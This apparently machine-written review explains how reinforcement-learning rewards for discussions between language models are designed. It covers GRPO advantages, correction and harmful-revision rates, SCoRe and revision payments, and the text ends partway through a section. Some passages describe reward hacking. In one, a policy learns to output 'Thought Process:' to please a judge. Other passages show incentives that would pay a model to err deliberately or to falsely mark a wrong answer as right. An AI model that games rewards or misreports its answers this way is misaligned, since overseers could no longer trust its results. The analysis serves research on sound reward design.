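# Rewarding reasoning quality, not only final answers, in discussions between language models

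## How language models discuss a question, and what a final-answer reward leaves out

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities, so two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently. Since 2023, researchers have used this variety by letting several copies, usually called agents, read one another's answers and try again. More recent work trains models to do this better by reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores their answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

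The standard score for reasoning tasks depends only on whether the final answer is right. It doesn't measure how an agent reasoned or why it changed its answer along the way. Several research groups have proposed rewards that do, building on how models discuss a question and how they are trained.

### A discussion, round by round

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced one of the first versions of the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent first answers the question alone. The program running the discussion then pastes the other agents' full answers into each agent's prompt and adds the request "can you give an updated response". The agents revise their answers, and the program repeats the sharing and revising for a set number of rounds.

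One of their transcripts asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 1 reaches 225 by guessing. Agent 2 calculates 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading this, agent 1 corrects its count of rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and gets 560. In the third round, it says it agrees with agent 2 and answers 595.

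In the notation of *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), agent *i* draws a first answer $y_{i,0}$ from the question $x$ alone. In round $t$ it receives $R_i^{(t)}$, the answers that it and its neighbours gave in round $t-1$, and produces $y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)})$, where $D$ is one round of reading and revising. All agents revise simultaneously, so none receives a new answer until the next round. After the last round, a vote returns the most frequent answer.

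With zero rounds of discussion, the procedure is a majority vote, so voting is the natural baseline. Using three agents and two rounds, Du and colleagues raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 77% for a single agent to 85%, while a vote without discussion reached 81%. Across seven benchmarks, Choi and colleagues attribute most of the usual gain to voting.

The design has changed little since. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies containing 151 distinct set-ups. In 72.2% of them every agent can read every other agent's messages, in 86.1% the agents receive each other's messages word for word, and in 81.5% all agents run on the same underlying model. The group decides the answer in 52.3% of the set-ups, and a separate judge does so in 39.1%. Among the 97 set-ups that specify a decision rule, majority vote is the most common,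 at 46.4%. Votes can tie, so the protocol in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) passes unresolved votes to a supervisor model.

### Debate before a judge

Motger and colleagues also found no agreed definition of "debate", and much of the literature uses the word for the cooperative exchange just described. It is clearer to call that a discussion and to keep "debate" for exchanges in which at least one participant is assigned to oppose another, usually before a judge.

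*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) first proposed debate in this narrower sense. Two agents state their answers and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice can point out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. If she instead says "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other. Under their rules, an agent that changes its mind for good reason is in effect conceding, even though such changes are the purpose of a discussion between agents.

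A recent version uses language models in all the roles. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, train one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. A weaker model, whose weights stay fixed, acts as judge and votes eight times. If six votes favour the solver, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge reads both the solution and the critique but is instructed to decide whether the final answer is correct, so adding a critic and a judge does not by itself make the reward depend on good reasoning.

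### Reinforcement learning from checked answers

The model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of responses to each question. A verifier, which is a program or trained model that scores answers for correctness, gives each response a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the tokens of the better responses more probable and those of the worse ones less probable.

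When the verifier is a program that compares the answer with a reference or runs generated code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, trace the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They write that RLVR is attractive because the reward is inexpensive, needs no human annotators, and has a reputation for being hard to game. But programs can make mistakes even when they only compare answers. A string-matching checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, and in one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of mathematically identical rewrites.

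A raw reward of 1 says little until one knows how the policy usually does on that question. Older methods trained a second model, about as large as the policy, to estimate this. Shao and colleagues, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), replaced it with the average of the group, and called the result Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If response *i* earns the reward $r_i$, and the rewards in its group have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then its advantage is

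$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

If only the first of four responses is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If two of the four were right, each right response would get +1 and each wrong one −1, so a right response gets a larger advantage when right responses are rarer. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Some later variants, including the one used in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the first example, the right response would then get +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

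The advantage sets the direction and strength of the update. For each token, the algorithm divides the new probability by the old one, multiplies this ratio by the advantage, and updates the model to increase the product. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a probability too much at once. With a limit of 0.2, there is no further benefit to raising the probability of a token in a good response once it has risen by 20%. Many versions also penalise drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

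In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI applied this recipe to a base model, with 16 responses per question. One reward checked the answer and another checked the format, and neither constrained the reasoning. Average accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The developers left the reasoning unconstrained because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover. Anyone who proposes rewarding good reasoning has to account for how much the model improved without such a reward.

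### Outcome rewards, process rewards and reward hacking

An outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, while a process reward depends on the steps, revisions or messages that led to the answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the difference in terms of timing, with an outcome reward that is zero at every token until the last and a step-level reward that arrives at the end of each step.

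When the only reward comes at the end, it is hard to work out which of perhaps thousands of tokens were responsible for it. This is known as the credit assignment problem. GRPO with outcome rewards does not try to solve it. As *VeriGate* (2026) points out, it gives every step of a response the same advantage. Training therefore makes good steps less likely when they appear in a failed solution, and makes mistakes more likely when the solution succeeds.

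Process rewards give a finer signal than a final-answer reward because they score each step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that computes each score as $r_i = R(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i)$, given the problem $p$, the steps so far and the new step $\tau_i$. *DeepSeekMath* uses such scores in GRPO by normalising them across the group, then giving each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Suppose the three steps of a solution have normalised scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.5. Tokens in the first step get −0.5, those in the second −1.0, and those in the third −1.5. The bad step gets the largest penalty, but the earlier steps are also penalised because their sums include its score. In a discussion, the scored unit could be a message or a revision.

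A person or program has to produce those scores, and a policy in training will learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Reward hacking means raising the reward while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal account in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that this condition is very strict, since over the set of all randomised policies it holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

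Gupta and Joshi describe a judge model that favored phrases that merely open a piece of reasoning. After a policy was trained against it, 94.26% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Detecting subtler cases requires comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues keep those answers out of training and use them to track how well the verdicts match. In their runs with no critic, the reward rose while the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy fell. DeepSeek-AI kept learned scorers, whether of outcomes or of steps, out of its reasoning tasks because of the same risk that a policy would exploit them.

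Whether a right answer with bad reasoning counts as a hack depends on what the designer wanted. Gupta and Joshi observe that the verifier makes a mistake by accepting such an answer if the aim is valid reasoning, but not if the aim is only a correct answer.

### Four agents and a lucky solution

An invented example illustrates the gap. A teacher has three boxes of five pens and gives away three pens, and four agents are asked how many are left. The correct answer is 12, but an agent that forgets the pens given away will say 15. The agents answer, read each other's messages, and answer again. The last column treats the four final answers as one group and applies the formula above.

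| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change | Final-answer reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 15 | right to wrong | 0 | −1 |
| B | 15 | 12 | wrong to right | 1 | +1 |
| C | 15 | 15 | none | 0 | −1 |
| D | 12 | 12 | none | 1 | +1 |

The vote ties in both rounds, with two agents right and two wrong, so the group's score shows no effect from the discussion. Yet B made a correction, a revision from a wrong answer to a right one, and A made a harmful revision, from right to wrong. A reward shared by the whole group is the same for both agents. Rewarding each agent for its own final answer does separate A from B, but it gives A the same reward as C, which was wrong all along, and B the same reward as D, which never needed correcting. The quality of a revision also depends on the reason for it, but B's reward is 1 whether it noticed the missing subtraction or copied D.

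A final-answer reward also doesn't measure an agent's effect on the others. If A's first message persuaded B, A helped the group but still received −1, and B received +1 even if it did harm by drawing A away from 12 with its first message. Finding out whether A persuaded B, for example, would require knowing what B would have answered without A's message, which a list of final answers doesn't show.

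This problem also occurs with a single agent. Suppose an agent writes that 3 × 5 = 16 and that 16 − 3 = 12. Both statements are false, but the errors cancel and the verifier gives a reward of 1. If the agent had made only the first mistake and subtracted correctly, it would have answered 13 and received 0. With this outcome reward, GRPO makes every token of the solution with two errors more likely.

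Errors rarely cancel, though, so over many questions sloppy arithmetic will lose more reward than it gains. This argument is weaker for flaws that regularly lead to the right answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts flawed solutions with correct answers into six types. Some are pure luck, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. Others look more like habits. For example, a model looking for a triangle's largest possible area assumes that the triangle is equilateral, and the equilateral case does have the largest area. Competition problems often have symmetrical answers, so a policy could plausibly be rewarded regularly for that assumption without proving it. *FAPO* (2025) reports that 20% to 40% of correct responses across various models contain flawed reasoning.

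Correct steps may not show how an agent reached its answer. An agent might write 3 × 5 = 15 and 15 − 3 = 12 after taking the 12 from another agent's message. Reasoning is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. A post-hoc justification is written to support an answer chosen on other grounds, and it may still be valid. A spurious justification appears to support the answer but does not, as with the two cancelling errors, even if the model really made those errors in reaching its answer. A reader can in principle check soundness from the text alone, but not faithfulness, which depends on how the text was produced. In the treasure-chest transcript, agent 1's last message repeats agent 2's figures and announces agreement without any new calculation. A final-answer reward would give it full credit whether agent 1 had checked the sum or simply gone along.

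## What discussion does to answers: measuring good and bad revisions

In the pen example, a correction and a harmful revision cancelled out in the group's score. Comparing each agent's answer before and after a turn brings out such changes. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Right after the turn | Wrong after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the turn | right answer kept | harmful revision |
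| Wrong before the turn | correction | still wrong |

The correction rate $c$ is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. The harmful-revision rate $h$ is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. If a fraction $a_0$ of the answers is right before the turn, the fraction right after it is

$$a_1 = a_0(1-h) + (1-a_0)\,c$$

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and start with 60 right.

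| System | Corrections | Correction rate | Harmful revisions | Harmful-revision rate | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 of 40 | 30% | 2 of 60 | 3% | 70 |
| Q | 30 of 40 | 75% | 20 of 60 | 33% | 70 |

Systems P and Q have the same final accuracy but need opposite remedies, because P keeps too many wrong answers and Q changes too many right ones.

The formula also shows that discussion raises accuracy only if $(1-a_0)c$ is larger than $a_0h$. An agent that starts with 90% of its answers right and loses 5% of those must correct 45% of its wrong answers to keep the same accuracy. The higher the initial accuracy, the larger the share of wrong answers an agent must correct to offset the same harmful-revision rate.

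### Grading a discussion one step at a time

The logic puzzles in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* let researchers follow these changes closely. Each puzzle has four to nine players. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents have to work out every player's role from the players' statements about one another. In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, so either both are truthful or both are lying. Olivia says that exactly one of the two is truthful, which must be false, so Olivia cannot be a knight. An agent that calls her one has made an error at an identifiable step.

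Three agents first assign roles to all the players, then discuss the players one at a time. After each discussion, every agent submits a revised solution. Because the researchers know the correct roles, they can see which discussion changed an answer and whether the change helped.

On four-player puzzles, the share that the group solved completely by voting rose from 17% to 69%, and the share that an individual agent solved rose from 35% to 77%. On eight-player puzzles, the group's share rose from 3% to 36%. Some of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than from the discussion, because the agents rework the whole solution after every player, and none of the study's six controlled comparisons has agents reworking a puzzle alone.

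For every model, more than 97% of agents that began a round in a correct majority were still right afterwards, a harmful-revision rate below 3%. Agents that began in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% in one of its teams. In a regression on final accuracy, these corrections had the largest positive weight of any kind of change, and the weight grew as the puzzles got harder.

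The researchers attributed the low correction rates to majority pressure, but a majority is also more likely to be wrong on a hard puzzle, which an agent would struggle with even on its own. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* by choosing the peers' answers themselves. They showed GPT-4o agents the answers of four peers and varied how many were correct, with 250 cases for each number. The agents were right 5.6% of the time when no peer was correct, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. Seeing the right answer therefore helped little when most of the peers gave a wrong one.

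The puzzle study also had a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, rate each agent's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing on a scale from 1 to 4. Noting that another agent had given the same role earned a 2, and finding an error and explaining it earned a 4. The researchers called an agent's behaviour rational if the agent followed opinions rated 3 or 4, whether its own or another agent's. Agents that behaved rationally ended up right more than 90% of the time. Those that behaved irrationally ended up right less than 55% of the time, except for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

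This is the most direct evidence in these studies that good grounds lead to good revisions, but it is weaker than the gap suggests. The judge could see the correct solution and was instructed to give a low rating to any agent that argued against correct reasoning, so highly rated opinions were more likely to be right. An agent could have become more accurate by following them without understanding the argument.

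### Losing right answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that discussion lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. They formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three tests, repeated with five random seeds. After two rounds of discussion, the group's vote was less accurate than a vote on the first answers in 21 of the 30 pairings of group and test. All ten groups got worse on common-sense questions, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points. The largest loss was on MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, where a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. Results were better on grade-school mathematics, where six groups improved. Many of the smaller differences are within the margin of error.

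More answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The fewer other agents shared an agent's right answer, the more likely the agent was to abandon it. Some agents that kept their right answers in the first round gave them up in the second.

Wynn and colleagues suspected that agents changed right answers to wrong ones out of sycophancy, a tendency to prefer answers that match other people's beliefs over correct ones. Political scientists have reduced partisan bias in answers to factual questions by paying people for correct ones, so the researchers wrote a new prompt that offered the agents a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with instructions to maximise their total. Right-to-wrong changes did not become significantly less common, and in many cases they became more common.

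Wynn and colleagues conclude that sycophancy alone cannot explain the losses. A promised payoff also doesn't help an agent tell a right answer from a wrong one. If an agent treats two dissenting peers as evidence that it has made a mistake, it would switch answers to try to maximise its payoff. The payoff was only text in a prompt and wasn't used to update the models' parameters, so the experiment does not show whether training with such a reward would work.

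### Repair or another attempt?

A model may change its answer just because it gets a second turn. Hao and colleagues measured how often this happens. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions, and the researchers used 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing those answers with the full reasoning.

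Reconsidering alone changed 37% of the answers. Seeing the others' answers raised this only to 47%, so counting every change would overstate the effect of discussion. But peers did have some effect, since 29.3% of the agents that kept their answer when reconsidering alone adopted a peer's answer when they saw it. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

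The counts for reconsidering alone show why starting accuracy matters. About 1,918 of the 5,200 first answers were right. The agents changed 452 of these to wrong answers and corrected 727 of the 3,282 wrong ones, which gives a harmful-revision rate of 23.6% and a correction rate of 22.2%. Accuracy still rose from 36.9% to 42.2%, because many more of the first answers were wrong than right.

Reading the other agents' reasoning raised individual accuracy further, to 45.9%, but did not improve the majority vote. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion corrected the vote on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. Models differ widely in how often they change their answers when reconsidering alone. On the same test,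 DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested whether a model's second answer corrects the first or is just another attempt. They compared letting a model see and revise its earlier answer with having it answer the question again without seeing that answer, and ran five models ten times in each condition. On a four-choice mathematics test, revising was no better or worse than starting again for four of the models, and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All five models did worse by revising when they rated the sentiment of film reviews. The only significant gain from revising in 15 comparisons was 1.8 points for Claude on questions about the order of events. Human annotators who revised their own answers improved from 83% to 88% on the mathematics test.

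The models had some ability to spot their mistakes. On the mathematics test, they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones. Finding the right answer was harder. When Tao and colleagues told the models that an answer was wrong, three options remained, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 found the right answer in 41.3% of these cases and Claude in 37.2%. GPT-4o, at 33.4%, did no better than guessing, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 were right only about 17% of the time. When told that an answer was right, the models kept it at least 97% of the time.

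Tao and colleagues argue that a model's first answer cannot reduce its uncertainty, because it contains no information from outside the model and the question. This is a good argument about information, but it applies less well to computation, since an agent that has written 3 × 5 = 16 can find the error by rechecking its work, without new facts. The results also depend on the prompt, which asked the models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. With a more neutral prompt, the models revised their film ratings far less often. The harm shrank but did not disappear.

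In a discussion, other agents can supply outside information. But when Tao and colleagues had models revise one another's mathematics answers, only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest, consistently helped, and how much it helped depended on how much weaker the first model was. We would expect this if DeepSeek-R1 mostly replaced the other model's answer with its own.

A model's second answer depends partly on its first. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, which have no right answer. For two of the models, Qian could read the probability of each option. When Qwen3.8-27B had seen only the question, it gave an average probability of 45.9% to the option it then chose. Once its own answer was in the text it was reading, this rose to 93.0%. If the second attempt had been independent of the first, the average would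 have stayed near 45.9%.

The agents' final choices matched their first ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group. Their stated agreement with each other's arguments varied much more. They reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, but in only 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Qian also secretly instructed some agents to oppose their partner's main conclusion. The partners changed their choice in 7.7% of these cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary discussions, so more argument does not necessarily lead to more revision. The questions had no correct answers, so these results don't show whether the agents should have changed their choices.

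### Why average accuracy might not move

Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect little from discussion between untrained agents. In their model, an agent has a positive weight for each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself. Let $p_{t-1}$ be the agent's chance of answering correctly and $S$ its total weight, so that the right answer has weight $p_{t-1}S$. If the agent reads $n$ answers and $k$ of them are right, its new chance is

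$$p_t = \frac{p_{t-1}S + k}{S + n}$$

Now suppose that the agents it reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. The expected value of $k$ is then $n\,p_{t-1}$, and the expected value of $p_t$ is

$$\frac{p_{t-1}S + n\,p_{t-1}}{S+n} = p_{t-1}$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The agent's chance of being right may go up or down in a particular discussion, but on average it stays the same.

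For example, three identical agents might each put weight 3 on the right answer and weight 2 on a single wrong one, so that each is right with probability 60%. Each agent then reads all three answers.

| Right answers among the three | Probability | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is 60%. Discussion makes the lucky groups better and the unlucky groups worse. It doesn't help the majority vote either, which in this example is right 64.8% of the time before the round and 64.2% after it.

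The result assumes that agents only count answers, so a right answer adds the same weight as a wrong one, however good the argument behind it. Agents in this model have no way to favour the truth, so it is not surprising that they don't move toward it. The result also depends on the condition on the averages, which holds when identical agents all read each other but can fail when each agent reads only its neighbours in a line or a ring, or when the agents differ in ability.

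In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B agents on medical questions stayed at 80% over five rounds, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth. They describe measured accuracy as essentially flat, which fits the medical results but not the logic results. On arithmetic, the agents averaged 54.0% in the first round of discussion, while single agents running the same model averaged 81.4%. The agents did worse on both logic and arithmetic than the theorem predicts.

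Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias toward the truth could add by making agents keep any right answer they gave, which brings the harmful-revision rate to zero. After five rounds, the group's accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary discussion. This method requires knowing the answers in advance. It also overstates how much harmful revisions lower accuracy, because an agent that guessed at random in every round would eventually hit the right answer and then have to keep it.

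Most replies to the martingale argument change one of its assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) gives more influence to confident answers. If confidence correlates with correctness, expected accuracy rises from round to round. More varied first answers can also help, because the group is more likely to start with a right one, but this alone leaves expected accuracy unchanged in later rounds. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term for the agent's private critique of the discussion. If training makes this critique favour the right answer, the agent's chance of being right rises on average. On this account, a reward should improve how an agent judges what it reads, since counting answers more carefully would not help.

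According to another theorem, described in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), a response that strongly supports the right answer makes the agents more likely to be right in the next round than they would be without one. In the example above, agents that see two right answers have a 62.5% chance of being right afterward, compared with 37.5% for agents that see none. This is compatible with the martingale result, which concerns the average over all possible discussions, including those in which no agent starts out right.

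*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that open-ended work has no fixed list of answers to count, and that a judge scores quality on a continuous scale. The proof therefore doesn't apply, so discussion may improve quality but isn't guaranteed to.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, instead changed the rules of the discussion. Each pair of agents used two different models and looked for errors in another model's responses. When the agents tried to reach consensus, the result was close to the average of the two, and the stronger agent often gave up a correct judgment. Under the new rules, the agents supply evidence the other has missed, concede correct points, and support their claims with quotations that must match the source exactly. A judge then decides. Across six pairs of models, this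 was the only protocol tested that scored higher on average than the stronger agent working alone. Checked quotations give well-supported messages more influence than unsupported ones, whereas an agent that only counts answers treats both the same.

### Changes that the answers don't show

Correction and harmful-revision rates compare answers, so they miss changes in reasoning that don't change the answer. In one of Qian's discussions, the models GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education matters more for boys than for girls. GPT-5.6 Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons: that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and rewrote its position but kept the same answer.

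The rates also count very different kinds of correction together. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, 487 agents kept their answers when they saw only their peers' answers but switched when they also read the reasoning. Of these, 146 moved to a right answer and 166 moved away from one. Any of the 146 may have followed a good argument or given way to a longer, more confident message. Challenging agents with sound and unsound objections shows more about when they keep or change their answers, but finding out whether an agent's stated reason caused the change requires a test that intervenes on the reasoning itself.

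## Paying for corrected answers, and why it can reward deliberate mistakes

A final-answer reward gives a corrected answer the same score as one that was right from the start, and an answer changed from right to wrong the same score as one that was wrong throughout. Training can separate these cases by checking the answers before and after the revision and basing part of the reward on the change. Researchers have mostly developed such rewards for a single model revising its own work, but they could also be given to each agent in a discussion.

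### SCoRe and the habit of not revising

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) started with a model whose answers got worse when it revised them. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a mathematics problem, received an instruction saying its solution might contain an error, and answered again. The instruction was the same whether or not the first answer was right. On 500 test problems, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second.

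Fine-tuning the model on examples of its own successful corrections didn't help, and the second attempt scored only 41.2%. Adding examples in which both answers were right prevented most of the harmful revisions but produced a net gain of only 0.4 points.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second attempt failed differently. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". A model can earn the full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct mistakes or by answering as well as it can the first time and repeating itself. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) describes the same collapse in models that read images. Revisions from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, became so rare that the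 model had few examples to learn from.

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model. First attempts therefore stay about as error-prone as before, and the model can earn more only by revising better. The second stage rewards both attempts. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

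$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1), \qquad \alpha = 10$$

Correcting a wrong answer earns 11, keeping a right answer earns 1, giving two wrong answers earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −10. Since $r_1$ is already fixed when the model revises, a right second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first attempt was right or wrong. Without the bonus, the difference would be 1. The bonus therefore increases the incentive to revise correctly without changing which answer earns more.

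After training, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Most of the improvement over the original model came from leaving right answers alone. The harmful-revision rate fell from 30% to 2%, while the correction rate rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. By contrast, the share of Python programming problems corrected on the second attempt nearly doubled, from 7.9% to 15.2%, and accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts.

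The bonus accounts for a small part of this. A version of SCoRe without it reached 62.6% on mathematics, solving nine fewer problems out of 500. The skill also seems narrow. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) found that models trained with SCoRe still gave up right answers when challenged about as often as models without that training.

### A separate payment for each kind of revision

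SCoRe's bonus is zero when a revision leaves a right answer right or a wrong answer wrong. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) found that more than 90% of revisions by large reasoning models did not change whether the answer was correct, and they wanted to discourage such revisions. Their model writes an answer, then a critique ending in a verdict of true or false, and then a revision if the verdict is false. The first stage of reinforcement learning rewards the first answer and the accuracy of the verdict. The second stage rewards the final answer and adds a reward that depends on the revision's effect. The table uses the coefficients from their appendix and leaves out a small reward for correct formatting.

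| First answer | What follows | Revision payment | Total with the final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | no revision | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | revised to right | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right | revised, still right | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | no revision | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | revised, still wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Right | revised to wrong | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With these numbers, what Han and colleagues describe as a reward for successful correction is a penalty on every revision, and the penalty is smallest when the revision works. An agent that is right the first time receives 0.1 more than one that makes a mistake and fixes it.

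The charge can discourage an agent from marking its own wrong answer as false. If an agent detects that its answer is wrong and has a probability $p$ of fixing it, revising earns $0.9p - 0.3(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 25%. The format rules require a revision after a verdict of false, and the second stage has no reward for accurate verdicts, so an agent with a smaller chance would earn more by declaring the wrong answer right. The 87% verdict accuracy that Han and colleagues report for their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model comes from the end of the first stage, before this incentive applies.

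That model averaged 48.0% over eight tests, compared with 46.7% for ordinary fine-tuning followed by GRPO. For two other models, the lead over the best alternative was less than one point. The second stage raised scores by 0.8 to 5.0 points over the first, but it also introduced the reward for the final answer, so it is hard to tell how much the rewards for revision contributed. The clearer benefit was that responses became shorter, by almost 50% on one mathematics test.

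*Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar table in an actual discussion, but to reward a small separate network rather than the agents. Three agents, each a different model, answer over three rounds, and the network chooses which earlier responses each agent will read, making one decision at a time. Its reward depends on whether the reading agent's answer was correct before and after each decision.

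| Reading agent's answer | Response kept | Response removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | $k \cdot a$ | $a$ |
| Right, becomes wrong | $-2a$ | – |
| Wrong, becomes right | $2a$ | – |
| Wrong, stays wrong | $-a/(N-1)$ | $-a/(N-1)$ |

$N$ is the number of agents. The scale $a$ is 1 in the first round and 1.5 in the second, because later decisions are closer to the final answer. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the network to try something else. With three agents, two failed decisions followed by a success still earn −0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = +1. The coefficient $k$, which ranges from −1 to 1, determines whether the network is rewarded or penalized for showing more responses to an agent that is already right.

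The trained network, called Conditional Progressive Pruning, reached 68.2% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 65.7% when every agent read everything. It gained 1.2 and 2.7 points on two other tests, each with 100 questions. The exact reward values may not matter much. In a later comparison on the mathematics problems, the full reward table gave 65.2% and a plain reward of +1 or −1 gave 64.3%, while repeated runs of each varied by about three points. Changing $k$ had a larger effect. When Ye and colleagues lowered it from 1 to −1, the network kept about 7 of the 18 possible connections instead of 16, and accuracy fell to 60.0%. Penalising messages to agents that were already right apparently removed useful messages too.

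### When a deliberate mistake pays

Ye and colleagues' network can't write a wrong answer in order to collect the payment for correcting it. An agent that writes both answers can. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 otherwise, and suppose the whole exchange earns

$$R = c_2 + a\,(c_2 - c_1) + w\,c_1$$

where $a$ is the size of the correction bonus and $w$ is the payment for a right first answer.

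| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $1 + w$ |
| Wrong | Right | $1 + a$ |
| Right | Wrong | $w - a$ |
| Wrong | Wrong | $0$ |

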